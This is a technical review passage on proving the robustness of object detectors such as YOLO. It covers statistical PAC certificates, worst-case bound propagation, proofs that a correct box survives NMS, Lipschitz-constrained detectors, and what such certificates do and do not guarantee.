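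## Statistical verification of full-size YOLO models

To make YOLOv3-tiny verifiable, Brückner and colleagues replaced its pooling layers, cropped and shrank the images, and limited each perturbation to one parameter. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Liu and colleagues verified medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 without any of these changes. They left the networks unmodified, used images of 640 by 640 pixels, let the noise vary independently at every pixel value, and included NMS in the analysis.

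In exchange, they give up the worst-case guarantee. Their certificate means that, with 98% confidence, the detector still finds a given object in at least 98% of randomly perturbed copies of the image. This could be useful for sensor noise, but it implies very little about robustness to an attacker. A much simpler test gives the same guarantee with 194 random copies instead of 37,000.

Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the 2% of copies on which the detector may fail, and "probably" to the 2% risk that the random sample was misleading.

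### Estimating the output range

The method first needs limits on the network's outputs. Liu and colleagues estimate that bound propagation could take more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a network of this size, so they use sampling instead. They run the detector on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and record how far each output moves from its original value.

These records are not reliable limits yet. By the paper's count, the network outputs 25,200 candidate boxes with 85 values each, or about two million numbers. In another 5,000 draws, each number has roughly a one-in-seven chance of beating its own record, so some of them almost certainly will. Liu and colleagues therefore draw 5,000 new copies x and compute a single stretch factor,

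c = largest value of |F(x)j − F(x0)j| / vj over all new copies x and all output numbers j,

where F(x0)j is the j-th output number on the original image and vj is its recorded movement. They then widen every range by this factor. Suppose the left edge of a box moved by at most 0.8 pixels in the first round and its score by at most 0.03. If some other output number now moves 1.2 times as far as its record, the ranges grow to 0.96 pixels and 0.036.

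Each draw contributes only one number to this second step, its own largest ratio. A future image falls outside the range only if its ratio exceeds the largest of 5,000 earlier ones, which is unlikely however many outputs the network has. To cover at least a share 1 − α of all random perturbations with confidence 1 − β, the theorem that Liu and colleagues use requires

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

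samples. For α = β = 0.0099 this is about 2,007, so 5,000 is more than enough. If they had treated the limit of each output number as a separate unknown, the same theorem would have required about a billion.

### Proving that a correct box survives NMS

The next part involves no sampling. It tries to prove that NMS keeps a correct box for every output in the estimated range. To do this, it looks for a candidate box i that meets two conditions, where τ is the required IoU:

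1. Everywhere in the range, box i has the right label, a confidence score of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the ground truth.
2. Nowhere in the range does a bad rival displace it. A bad rival has the right label and a score at least as high as box i, overlaps box i with an IoU of at least 0.45, and has an IoU below τ with the ground truth.

One box i that meets these conditions is enough to guarantee that NMS keeps a correct box for every output in the range. NMS deletes box i only if it keeps an overlapping box of the same class with at least the same score. Since that other box has the right label, it could be incorrect only if its IoU with the ground truth were below τ. The second condition excludes such bad rivals, so any box that replaces box i is also correct and the object remains detected.

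In the first section's two-box example, box B is a bad rival of box A, so A does not qualify. Liu and colleagues check the conditions with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They avoid the division in the IoU with the same rearrangement as Elboher and colleagues, and find the lowest possible IoU by repeatedly halving an interval. Most boxes cannot interfere with the object and are discarded beforehand, so the check takes only 4.9 seconds per object on average.

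The pseudocode in the paper's appendix does not fully match the theorem. It separates boxes that certainly have the right label from boxes that might have it, and searches for rivals only in the second group. In the two-box example, both boxes always have the right label, so the procedure as printed would never compare A with B and would wrongly certify the object. The code behind the published results may handle this case correctly, but anyone who reimplements the method should follow the theorem.

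Some newer detectors may not need this step. Vina writes in *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment* that the YOLO26 models released in January 2026 can run without NMS. A proof for such a detector would need little more than the first condition.

### Removing outputs that the network does not produce

The estimated range treats all output numbers as independent, so it contains many combinations that the network never produces. If the NMS step finds a failing output y, the third part of the method estimates how far y is from the network's actual outputs. It then removes a ball around y from the range and repeats the NMS step.

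The distance from y to the nearest sampled output would be a poor estimate. With so many dimensions, random samples rarely come close to any particular output, even one that the network can produce. Liu and colleagues therefore first measure how close samples come to outputs that are known to be real. They take 3,000 sampled outputs, compare each with 10 others, and record the smallest distance B and the largest distance A. The highest value of B/(A − B) among the 3,000 is a constant C. With 2,000 new samples, they then measure the nearest distance Bm and the farthest distance Am to the suspect output, and remove a ball of radius

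d = max(0, (Bm − C(Am − Bm)) / (1 + 2C)).

Suppose real outputs are between 9 and 11 units apart, so that C = 9/2 = 4.5. If the suspect output is also between 9 and 11 units from the samples, it looks like a real output, so d is 0 and nothing is removed. If it is between 30 and 31 units away, d is (30 − 4.5)/10 = 2.55. The ball is much smaller than the observed gap of 30, so the step is cautious. The paper proves that, with high confidence, at most a share α of random perturbations produce an output inside the ball.

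One round of this refinement raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and noise level. It also weakens the guarantee, from 99% of perturbations with 99% confidence to 98% with 98%. If a failing output remains after one round, the method returns "unsafe". For the full-size models, "unsafe" means only that the proof failed, because the network may never produce the remaining output.

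### The guarantee in exact terms

For T rounds of refinement, the theorem for the whole method states that

share of perturbed images on which the object is detected > 1 − (1 + T)α,

with a confidence of at least

1 − β − T(β + 2(1 − q)^M).

Here M = 2,000 is the number of new samples in the third part, and q = 1/200 is a setting of its distance estimate. With T = 1 and α = β = 0.0099, both figures are just over 98%. The third part can reuse the earlier samples for its constant C, so the total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples per object.

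The certificate applies to one object in one image, with one noise distribution and one IoU threshold. The object counts as detected if at least one box in the final list has the right label and enough overlap. The certificate allows the detector to miss the object in one of every 50 perturbed copies. For a camera recording 30 frames a second with fresh noise in each, this would allow a miss about every 1.7 seconds.

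### Tests on 527 objects

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. They drew the noise uniformly from ±1/255 or ±2/255 (one or two grey levels). Verification took 43 to 147 seconds on average, apparently per object, on a server with eight V100 graphics processors.

To check the certificates, they applied a million more random perturbations to each object. The table gives results for five of the models at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the smaller noise level first. The numbers of certified objects are calculated from the published percentages.

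| Model | Robust in the million-draw test | Certified | Certified but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 390 / 379 | 374 / 325 | 4 / 2 |
| YOLO11m | 363 / 346 | 350 / 324 | 5 / 2 |
| YOLOv8x | 385 / 370 | 366 / 333 | 0 / 1 |
| YOLOv5x | 387 / 372 | 368 / 338 | 1 / 1 |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 364 / 356 | 348 / 311 | 0 / 0 |

Across all eight models and both noise levels, between 98.6% and 100% of the certified detections were robust in the test. The method did not certify between 2.7% and 14.8% of the objects that were robust in the test. The paper does not specify whether "robust" means surviving all million draws or only 98% of them. If it means all of them, the few certified detections that were not robust may not contradict their certificates, each of which allows up to 20,000 failures in a million draws.

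The noise was mild. For YOLO11x, 137 objects were not robust to noise of one grey level, and doubling the noise added only 11 more. The detector therefore probably misses or badly locates most of the 137 even without noise. Liu and colleagues write that they did not use stronger noise in their main tests because it makes the networks so fragile that a few samples are enough to find a failure.

In a smaller test on 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise of one third or two thirds of a grey level, they reported that 100% of YOLO11x certificates held up. In another test, they adapted the NMS step to rule out invented objects, and all certificates held up again, but this test used only 10 images.

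### Random noise and an attacker's noise

A million random draws sounds thorough, but they cover almost none of what an attacker could do. A simple linear function shows this. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has n = 3 × 640 × 640 = 1,228,800 values. Suppose a confidence score depends on all of them with equal weight, and each value can change by up to ε. An attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, and the effects add up to nε (times the weight). Random changes mostly cancel. A uniform change between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so the sum has a standard deviation of ε√(n/3). The ratio of the two is

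nε / (ε√(n/3)) = √(3n) = 1,920.

The worst case is therefore 1,920 standard deviations from the random average. The largest effect in a million random draws would typically be about five standard deviations, or about 0.25% of the worst case. If an attacker could lower the score by 0.96, the largest drop in a million random draws would typically be about 0.0025. The gap is largest when all the weights are equal, but even if only 1% of the values affected the score, the worst case would still be 192 standard deviations from the average.

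Detectors are not linear, but research on classifiers suggests the same conclusion. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) proved that nonlinear classifiers can resist random noise while remaining vulnerable to worst-case noise, provided their decision boundaries do not curve too sharply. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that tolerated at least 15 times as much uniform random noise as adversarial noise. *CAPM* (2024) tested whether random sampling could replace a verifier. The sampled limits on the output matched the true ones with 3 inputs but fell well short with 784, even though the network was a single linear layer.

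The output range that Liu and colleagues estimate has the same weakness. It contains nearly all outputs under random noise, but an attacker's image could produce an output far outside it.

### Certified bounds above an attack's result

Liu and colleagues attacked the detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most reduces the intersection over union (IoU) while staying within the noise limit. They then measured the average distance between their certified lower bounds on the IoU and the IoU after the attack. For YOLO11x with noise of 2/255 and a threshold of 0.5, this distance was 0.50, compared with 0.62 for a baseline they call RCPN, which they ran with a million random draws. They conclude that their bounds are tighter than the baseline's.

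This would be a good argument for a worst-case verifier, whose bounds must lie at or below the result of any attack, but many of the bounds here must lie above it. IoU ranges from 0 to 1, so if the baseline's bounds are on average 0.62 above the attack's results, those results average at most 0.38. Bounds that were all below the attack's results could then differ from them by at most 0.38 on average, but the actual distance is 0.50. This assumes that PGD finds IoU values at least as low as random draws do. The same reasoning applies to all eight models at this noise level.

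The paper's ablation study, which varies the two NMS thresholds, reports much smaller distances of 0.07 to 0.16 for the method and 0.36 to 0.48 for the baseline. The paper does not explain why these distances are smaller. A label on the plot seems to suggest that they are averages of signed differences. If so, bounds above and below the attack's results partly cancel, and the positive averages again mean that the bounds are higher than the attack's results on average.

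None of this contradicts the 98% guarantee, because images like the attacker's almost never occur at random. But it undermines the claim of tighter bounds. The baseline's bounds are further from the attack's results because they are higher, and for a guarantee about random noise, a higher lower bound is better as long as it is true.

### A plain test with 194 draws

Liu and colleagues do not compare their method with the simplest alternative, which is to run the complete detector on random copies of the image and count how often it loses the object. If it failed on more than 2% of all perturbed copies, the chance of seeing no failure in 194 independent draws would be below

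0.98^194 ≈ 0.0198.

So 194 draws without a failure show, with 98% confidence, that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of copies, which is the same guarantee for the same object and threshold. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, gives the rule in a slightly more conservative form, N ≥ ln(1/β)/α, which requires 196 draws. The test needs no separate proof about NMS because every draw runs NMS. The lowest IoU among the draws is also a lower bound for at least 98% of copies, with the same confidence.

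The paper's 37,000 samples look few next to its figures for other methods, which are more than 11 million for the baseline and more than 100 million for DeepPAC, another statistical method. But the baseline needs 11 million only because Liu and colleagues treat the IoU of each of the 25,200 candidate boxes as a separate unknown. Checking whether a detector keeps finding one car requires a single number per draw, the IoU of the best correctly labelled box after NMS. The formula for a single unknown, in the paper's appendix, gives 854 samples for the 98% guarantee.

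If the plain test used all 37,000 samples and found no failures, it would show with 98% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.011%, or about 1 in 9,500. If ten of the samples failed, the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for samples with two possible outcomes, would still put the failure rate below about 0.05%.

One advantage of the more complicated method is that a single estimated range could in principle answer questions about every object in the image, although the paper's count of 37,000 samples is for each object separately. The plain test can also be extended to many objects with few samples, since 504 per object would be enough for a joint confidence of 98% across all 527 objects. The range also adds a safety margin, because an object fails if any output in the range loses it, even an output that never occurred in the samples. This may screen out some rare failures,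 but the theorem guarantees no more than 98%.

The NMS proof is probably the most valuable part, as it works for any output range, no matter how that range was obtained. If bound propagation could supply a worst-case range for a full-size detector, this step could turn it into a worst-case proof that the object stays in the final list.

Liu and colleagues have a worst-case version of the refinement step for small networks. It computes a proven lower bound on the distance between a suspect output and any output the network can produce. It raised the certified IoU on a six-layer, single-box runway network from Cohen and colleagues, but the test did not include NMS.

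### The dispute over soundness

In their review of earlier work, Brückner and colleagues write that the method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They give no example or further argument. Whether they are right depends on what one takes the certificate to guarantee.

Liu and colleagues state the property as a probability from the start and acknowledge that PAC methods cannot provide deterministic guarantees. Their certificates would be unsound if read as claims that the detector finds the object in every image within the noise limit. The method never searches for the worst case, so it can certify an object that an attack can make the detector miss.

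If the claim is about 98% of random perturbations, the theorem supports it, apart from the 2% risk that the sample is misleading. Some researchers would still not call that sound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) says a major limitation of sampled bounds is that they are correct only up to a chosen confidence. The remark about small models is harder to explain, since the YOLO paper uses worst-case verification for the small runway network. The gap in the NMS pseudocode would be a better reason to doubt soundness, but Brückner and colleagues do not mention it.

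Liu and colleagues in effect reply in an appendix, where they write that they are concerned with realistic perturbations such as sensor noise, not adversarial attacks. They consider a network acceptable in practice if it withstands such noise with high probability, and they say that demanding complete robustness often makes a network perform much worse. This position is reasonable, and the accuracy that smoothed detectors lose supports it. But it does not fit well with the rest of the paper, where they describe vanishing objects as a "threat" and judge the bounds by their distance from an attack.

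It also makes the choice of noise important. Uniform noise of up to one grey level has a standard deviation of only 0.58 grey levels and is independent from pixel to pixel. Real camera noise is often much stronger in the dark, and image processing inside the camera spreads it across neighbouring pixels. The paper also tests Gaussian and "salt-and-pepper" noise, but its salt-and-pepper noise changes 5% of the values by one grey level, whereas the term usually means pixels turned black or white. The theorem holds for any distribution from which one can draw independent samples, so an engineer could use noise measured from the actual camera, and the plain test would work with the same samples.

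## Why worst-case proofs stop short of production detectors

Nobody has yet produced a worst-case proof about the network of a full-size detector. The methods that scale to full-size detectors either certify a procedure built around the network or give only a probabilistic guarantee.

| Method | Detector | Input in pixels | What the guarantee covers | Changes | Property | NMS included | Guarantee |
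|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN | not given | smoothed detector | Euclidean length up to 0.36 | IoU above 0.5, right label | yes | worst-case, apart from sampling error |
| COMMIT | five 3D car detectors | 64 × 87, plus lidar for four | smoothed detector | rotation or distance of one car | score of 0.8, or IoU of 0.5 | not needed for one car | worst-case, 95% confidence, one unproved assumption |
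| DetectorGuard | YOLOv4 and others | 416 × 416 | original with an alarm | one patch | partial detection or an alarm | yes | worst-case |
| ObjectSeeker | YOLOR, Swin Mask R-CNN | up to 1280 | original run on masked copies | one patch | right label, partial overlap | yes | worst-case |
| VerifIoU | small runway and digit networks | up to 256 × 256 | original | pixel noise, brightness, contrast | IoU of 0.5 | no | worst-case |
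| Overlap test as layers | small single-box networks | up to 224 × 224 | original | pixel noise | IoU of 0.5, right label | no | worst-case |
| VNN-COMP benchmark | reduced YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | modified | pixel noise | one box keeps its label and score | no | worst-case for most tools |
| IoUCert | SSD, YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | modified pooling | brightness, contrast, blur | IoU of 0.5, right label | highest-scoring box only | worst-case |
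| Statistical verification | YOLOv3 to YOLO11 | 640 × 640 | original | random pixel noise | object found | yes | 98% of copies, 98% confidence |

Two other verifiers for small detectors resemble VerifIoU. Chowdhury and colleagues used star sets. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar used interval bounds to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 on runway crops of 128 by 128 pixels, with noise that varies at every pixel.

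Smoothing, masking and statistical verification only require running the detector, so they work at any size. The other methods compute bounds through every layer, and none has handled images larger than 256 by 256 pixels.

### Memory and image size

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, 25 times as many as one of 128 by 128, and the memory a verifier needs can grow much faster than that. Liu and colleagues estimate that bound propagation at the larger size would need 5,000 gigabytes, about 156 times the memory of the graphics card on which Brückner and colleagues ran IoUCert.

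CROWN expresses the limit on each output as a linear function of the input, with one coefficient per input value. At 640 by 640 pixels, an anchor-based YOLO trained on COCO has 25,200 candidate boxes with 85 values each, or 2,142,000 outputs. By a rough count, the lower limits alone would need 2.6 trillion coefficients, which fill about 10,500 gigabytes at four bytes each. The YOLOv3-tiny for runways has 240 boxes with six values each at 128 by 128 pixels, so its lower limits would need about 0.28 gigabytes.

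A verifier can save memory by handling a few outputs at a time, but this takes longer. It also needs bounds on the values of the neurons inside the network, because it can't enclose an activation function between lines without knowing the range of its input. The first layer of YOLOv3-tiny has 262,144 neurons at 128 by 128 pixels and 6.6 million at 640 by 640. For a one-parameter change such as brightness, the verifier needs only one input coefficient per output, but the number of inner neurons stays the same.

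IoUCert's running time also grew faster than the number of pixels. At a brightness limit of 0.1, verifying YOLOv3-tiny took 20 seconds per image at 64 by 64 pixels and 191 seconds at 128 by 128, which has four times as many pixels. If the time kept growing at this rate, a 640 by 640 image would take about nine and a half hours, even for this small network and a single brightness parameter. This is a crude extrapolation from two separately trained models.

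### Loose limits in deep networks

Suppose two values u and v each lie within 0.01 of zero. One layer computes p = u + v and q = u − v, and the next computes (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2, which are u and v again. Interval arithmetic puts p and q within 0.02 of zero, and then the two results within 0.02 as well. The computed range has doubled although the values are the same. After ten such pairs of layers, it would be 1,024 times too wide.

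CROWN avoids this loss because its backward substitution cancels the terms exactly, but a ReLU between the layers makes the cancellation inexact. If a ReLU's input can lie anywhere between −r and r, even the tightest pair of parallel lines bounding its output is r/2 apart. A wider input range therefore makes the bounds looser, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

Wider ranges also leave more neurons that could be either on or off. Suppose a layer has 262,144 ReLU neurons whose inputs, on the original image, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the limits allow each input to move by up to 0.01 in either direction, about 1% of the neurons, or 2,600, could be on or off. If the limits allow 0.64, the share rises to 64%, or about 168,000 neurons, and branch and bound may have to split on any of them.

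Whether a network can be verified seems to depend more on the size of the perturbation set and the width of the resulting ranges than on the size of the network. In the 2025 verification competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and proved 17 of them. Kaulen and colleagues explain that some of these queries let only one pixel change.

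### Thousands of competing boxes

The 25,200 candidate boxes come from three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, with three boxes per cell. They form about 317 million pairs in which one box might suppress the other. The newer YOLOv8 and YOLO11 predict one box per cell, which leaves 8,400 boxes and 35 million pairs.

The pairs also affect each other. Suppose box B would delete box A, but box C scores higher than B and deletes it first. If C does not overlap A, A survives. An exact description of NMS must account for all such chains, and the score order of the boxes can change within the perturbation set.

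The NMS check of Liu and colleagues avoids these chains and takes only a few seconds per object because it can discard most boxes beforehand, which keeps the number of pairs manageable when the limits on the network's outputs are tight. If every score could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the check could not discard any box by its score. NMS is therefore a smaller obstacle than the network itself.

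### Components of current detectors

Most current real-time detectors are YOLO models or transformer detectors descended from DETR, which appeared in 2020. Maritime systems, for example, use both. *Engineering of a High-throughput Multi-Camera Scale-invariant Collision Avoidance Pipeline* (Klein, Lye and Stoppe, 2026) runs YOLO on patches cut from the images of several cameras. *Increasing the Efficiency of DETR for Maritime High-Resolution Images* (Yehuala, Hao and Lehtola, 2026) adapts DETR to find buoys and vessels.

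Production detectors contain parts that the networks in worst-case proofs mostly lack. YOLO11, for example, has max pooling, an attention block, a prediction head without anchor boxes, and a smooth activation function in most layers. Brückner and colleagues describe attention layers and anchor-free heads as "highly challenging for current verifiers".

The leading tools support most of these components. Alpha-beta-CROWN can bound max pooling, sigmoid and transformers, and PyRAT also lists softmax as supported. But a tool can support a component and still compute bounds too loose to prove robustness.

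Brückner and colleagues found max pooling much harder to verify than average pooling, because a verifier has to enclose the maximum between linear limits. If a pooling layer receives four values between 0 and 1, their maximum is at most 1 and also at most their sum. When all four values are 0.5, those two limits are 1 and 2, but the true maximum is 0.5. For some perturbations, the looser limits only slow verification down. With motion blur at a strength of 0.3, all 50 images passed with either kind of pooling, but verification took an average of 347 seconds with max pooling and 17 seconds with average pooling.

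**Smooth activations.** Many recent YOLO models use SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. Once the verifier splits a ReLU's input range at zero, the function is exactly linear on each side, but SiLU stays curved. Between 0 and 2, the straight line joining SiLU's end points is up to 0.15 above the curve, and after another split at 1 the gap is about 0.05. The verifier can make this error as small as needed, but each reduction takes more splits.

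**Attention.** An attention layer replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j, where a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The scores s_ij are products of features, so the image affects every factor in the formula. Suppose two positions have values v1 = 10 and v2 = 20, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Because the weights add up to 1, the output lies between 14 and 16. A method that bounds each weight separately gets 12 to 18, a range three times as wide.

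The 2025 competition included a benchmark of two attention-based image classifiers. They had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and took images of 32 by 32 pixels. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 queries, for noise of one grey level. Its developers had already removed the images that a simpler method could prove, so the share for ordinary images would be higher. But these networks divide an image into at most 16 patches, which gives at most 256 attention scores per head (a set of scores that the layer computes separately). A detector that takes 640-by-640 images has 400 positions on its coarsest grid, which would give 160,000 scores per head.

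**Anchor-free heads** predict how far each edge of the box is from a point in the grid cell. If the network outputs the four distances directly, this should be easier to verify than the anchor formulas, because each output moves just one edge. The exact limits of VerifIoU then apply without conversion. YOLOv8 and YOLO11 are harder to verify because they output 16 numbers per edge, turn them into weights with a softmax, and take a weighted average of 16 possible distances. Adding the same constant to all 16 numbers doesn't move the edge, so different outputs can produce the same box. IoUCert's method does not carry over to these heads because it requires each box to come from exactly one set of outputs.

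### Detectors without NMS

YOLO26 can run without NMS because its training rewards a single high-scoring box per object, so the final step only has to pick the highest-scoring boxes. DETR also trains its network to give one box per object, from a fixed number of candidates.

A proof that such a detector finds an object only has to show that one box keeps its label, position and score, and that the detector doesn't drop it because too many other boxes score higher. Proving that the detector reports no nonexistent objects is also simpler, because it takes one inequality for each other box, showing that the box's score stays below the threshold.

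However, without NMS the network has to suppress duplicate boxes itself, which can make the scores harder to bound. Suppose two boxes, P and Q, both fit a car. An ordinary detector gives both a high score over the whole perturbation set, so a proof can use either one. A detector without NMS should give only one of them a high score, and a change in brightness may shift which one it chooses. P's score might fall from 0.8 to 0.2 while Q's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector finds the car at every brightness, but neither box stays above the threshold throughout. The verifier has to split the brightness range and use P in one half and Q in the other. When more than a million pixel values can vary independently, finding such a split could take a great deal of computation.

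Dropping NMS simplifies a step that was already manageable. In transformer detectors, attention probably adds more difficulty than dropping NMS removes. No one seems to have published a worst-case proof for either kind of detector.

### Rounding and quantisation

Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore has no effect, while adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. Different processors may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

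Such differences matter when a property only just holds. Kaulen and colleagues list 7 incorrect results on the regular benchmarks of the 2025 competition if counterexamples must hold exactly, and 58 if they may miss by up to one millionth. Both counts exclude a tool that relies on sampling.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards, as PyRAT does. To cover the deployed network, the proof also needs a margin larger than any rounding error in the detector's calculations. This becomes difficult at low precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, which is similar to the noise limits in VerifIoU's runway tests.

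Quantisation changes the network much more. Engineers often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and power. If the weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, the 256 available values are about 0.004 apart, and rounding can change each weight by up to 0.002. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1 could then shift by almost 2 in the worst case, though a typical shift would be about 0.04. The quantised network is a different function, so a certificate for the original doesn't cover it without a proven limit on the difference.

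Average accuracy can hide the effects of quantisation. *Fully Onboard Low-Power Localization with Semantic Sensor Fusion on a Nano-UAV* (2023) describes a small YOLOv5 that runs on a tiny drone. Its average AP over ten classes fell from about 0.70 at full precision to 0.685 after quantisation, but AP for plants fell by at least half and AP for some other classes rose. A certificate concerns individual images, so the small change in the average is little reassurance.

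The alternative is to verify the quantised network directly. The 2025 competition included an extreme case, traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 queries and proved none. The queries allowed changes of up to 15 grey levels, so this result is probably due more to the networks' fragility than to the verifier.

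### Smaller images

Shrinking the image is the simplest way to reduce the computation a proof needs. If each value in the small image is an average of values in the camera image, noise of at most ε per value remains at most ε after shrinking. A certificate for the small image then also covers the camera image, if we ignore any rounding to whole grey levels.

Shrinking the input images lowers accuracy, especially in the position of the boxes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the YOLOv3-tiny of Brückner and colleagues had a mean AP 12 points lower at 64 by 64 pixels than at 128 by 128. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the gap was 30 points (40.9% against 71.2%). Yehuala and colleagues also warn that shrinking or splitting high-resolution images often lowers accuracy or requires extra processing.

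Splitting the image into tiles keeps the detail. A 640-by-640 image would need 81 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, overlapping by half. At IoUCert's 191 seconds per tile, verification would take 4.3 hours, less than half the extrapolated time for the whole image. But an object larger than a tile would never appear whole, and the system would have to merge boxes from neighbouring tiles, which brings back the NMS problem. Klein and colleagues use patches to handle objects of different sizes, so tiling is at least a realistic design for a detector.

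Some deployed detectors already use small images. The drone's YOLOv5 takes 256-by-192 images, which have only three times as many pixels as IoUCert's largest. Low-power devices may therefore be a more realistic target for worst-case proofs than 640-by-640 models, if the verifier can handle quantisation.

### Faster verifiers

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The alpha-beta-CROWN team reports that a new way of discarding parts of the problem more than halved both the problem's size and the running time when they verified controllers.

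Such gains help most when a proof is already nearly complete. In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so a verifier that is twice as fast can handle only one more neuron in the same time. Tighter bounds can help more because they may decide thousands of neurons at once.

At this scale, finding a failure is much easier than proving that none exists. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, two tools took 13 to 15 seconds to refute each query on the Collins Aerospace network, which has 1.2 million inputs. A tool can confirm a refutation by running the network once on the image that causes the failure.

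### Networks with limited sensitivity

An alternative to improving the verifier is to build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly. A network is L-Lipschitz if changing its input by a Euclidean length d changes its output by at most L · d. The values of L for successive layers multiply, so a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD on this principle. They arrange each convolution's weights as a matrix M, rescale it, and repeatedly replace it with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. M stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and each replacement pushes these factors towards 1. A factor of 0.6, for example, becomes 0.79, then 0.94, then 0.99. Keeping the factors close to 1, instead of only capping them at 1, stops the training signal from fading as it passes through the layers.

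They also replace the ReLUs with a function that sorts the values within small groups, which leaves their combined length unchanged. They replace most max pooling layers with the square root of the sum of squares. One overlapping max pooling layer remains and multiplies the constant by 3. The same constraints apply to the part that predicts class scores but not to the part that predicts box coordinates, and NMS is unchanged.

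A variant called SLipSSD rescales the layers' outputs, which improves accuracy on difficult images but allows larger changes. Lébé and colleagues also applied the design to FCOS, an anchor-free detector. They tested the detectors with six attacks on the KITTI street scenes and four on 1,000 runway images. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, without an attack and under perturbations of Euclidean length 1.

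| Detector | KITTI, no attack | KITTI, attacked | Runways, no attack | Runways, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 | 95.1 | 1.6 to 16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 to 76.3 | 95.4 | 15.4 to 34.8 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 to 76.4 | 94.8 | 20.3 to 47.7 |
| FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 to 66.7 | 96.5 | 2.2 to 16.0 |
| LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 to 74.7 | 88.8 | 37.4 to 87.7 |

On these two datasets, the constrained SSD models lose at most three points of accuracy without an attack and keep far more of their accuracy than ordinary ones when attacked. The loss without an attack was much larger on Pascal VOC, which is more varied. Training takes about twice as long, and the constraints rule out starting from standard pretrained weights, but the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary SSD.

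The design also works alongside adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. On Pascal VOC with attacks of length 5, an adversarially trained SLipSSD did slightly worse than an adversarially trained SSD on the two attacks used in training, but better on the four others, by up to 15 points.

All these figures are test results, not certificates. With a known Lipschitz constant, however, some certificates would need only one run of the network and no bound propagation. For example, if the vector of a box's class scores is 3-Lipschitz and the leading class is ahead by a gap g, no perturbation shorter than g/(3√2) can change the label.

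The required gap still grows with image size. Changing every value of a 640-by-640 colour image by one grey level gives a perturbation of length 4.35, so the gap would have to exceed 18. At 128 by 128 pixels, a gap of 3.7 would be enough.

Lébé and colleagues left the box coordinates unconstrained because it is still unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous quantities. They excluded transformer detectors because no one has settled how to constrain self-attention. They chose SSD over YOLO partly because YOLO's building blocks are harder to control.

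## What a certificate lets one claim about a detector

With IoUCert, Brückner and colleagues proved that in 42 of 50 test images, their YOLOv3-tiny finds the runway at every brightness shift of up to 0.3. The table lists what one can and cannot claim about the detector from these 42 certificates.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In this test image, the detector finds the runway at every brightness shift up to 0.3. | Yes | This is what the verifier proved, assuming exact arithmetic. |
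| It does so in 84% of the test images. | Yes, among images it handled correctly without a shift | The test left out all other images. |
| It will do so in 84% of new runway images. | Only roughly | The true share could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%, and only for similar images. |
| An attacker cannot hide the runway. | Only if the attacker can do nothing except shift the brightness | The proof does not cover patches or noise at individual pixels. |
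| The detector works in fog or low sun. | No | Both change some parts of the image more than others. |
| The aircraft will land safely. | No | A landing also depends on the position estimate and the flight controls. |

Whether a certificate covers attacks depends on the method. ObjectSeeker's certificates hold against an attacker who uses one patch, but the statistical certificates for full-size YOLO models cover only random noise.

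### Images without a ground-truth box

A camera in flight delivers images without ground-truth boxes, so nobody can issue a certificate like IoUCert's for them. One can only compare the detector's outputs with each other and prove that

IoU(f(x0), f(x)) ≥ t for every image x in the perturbation set around x0,

where x0 is the recorded image and f(x0) is the detector's box for it. In a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, 24029-3, ISO/IEC use the word "stability" for such a property and define it as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". If the detector has drawn its box around a motorway, a stability certificate guarantees only that the box will stay on the motorway.

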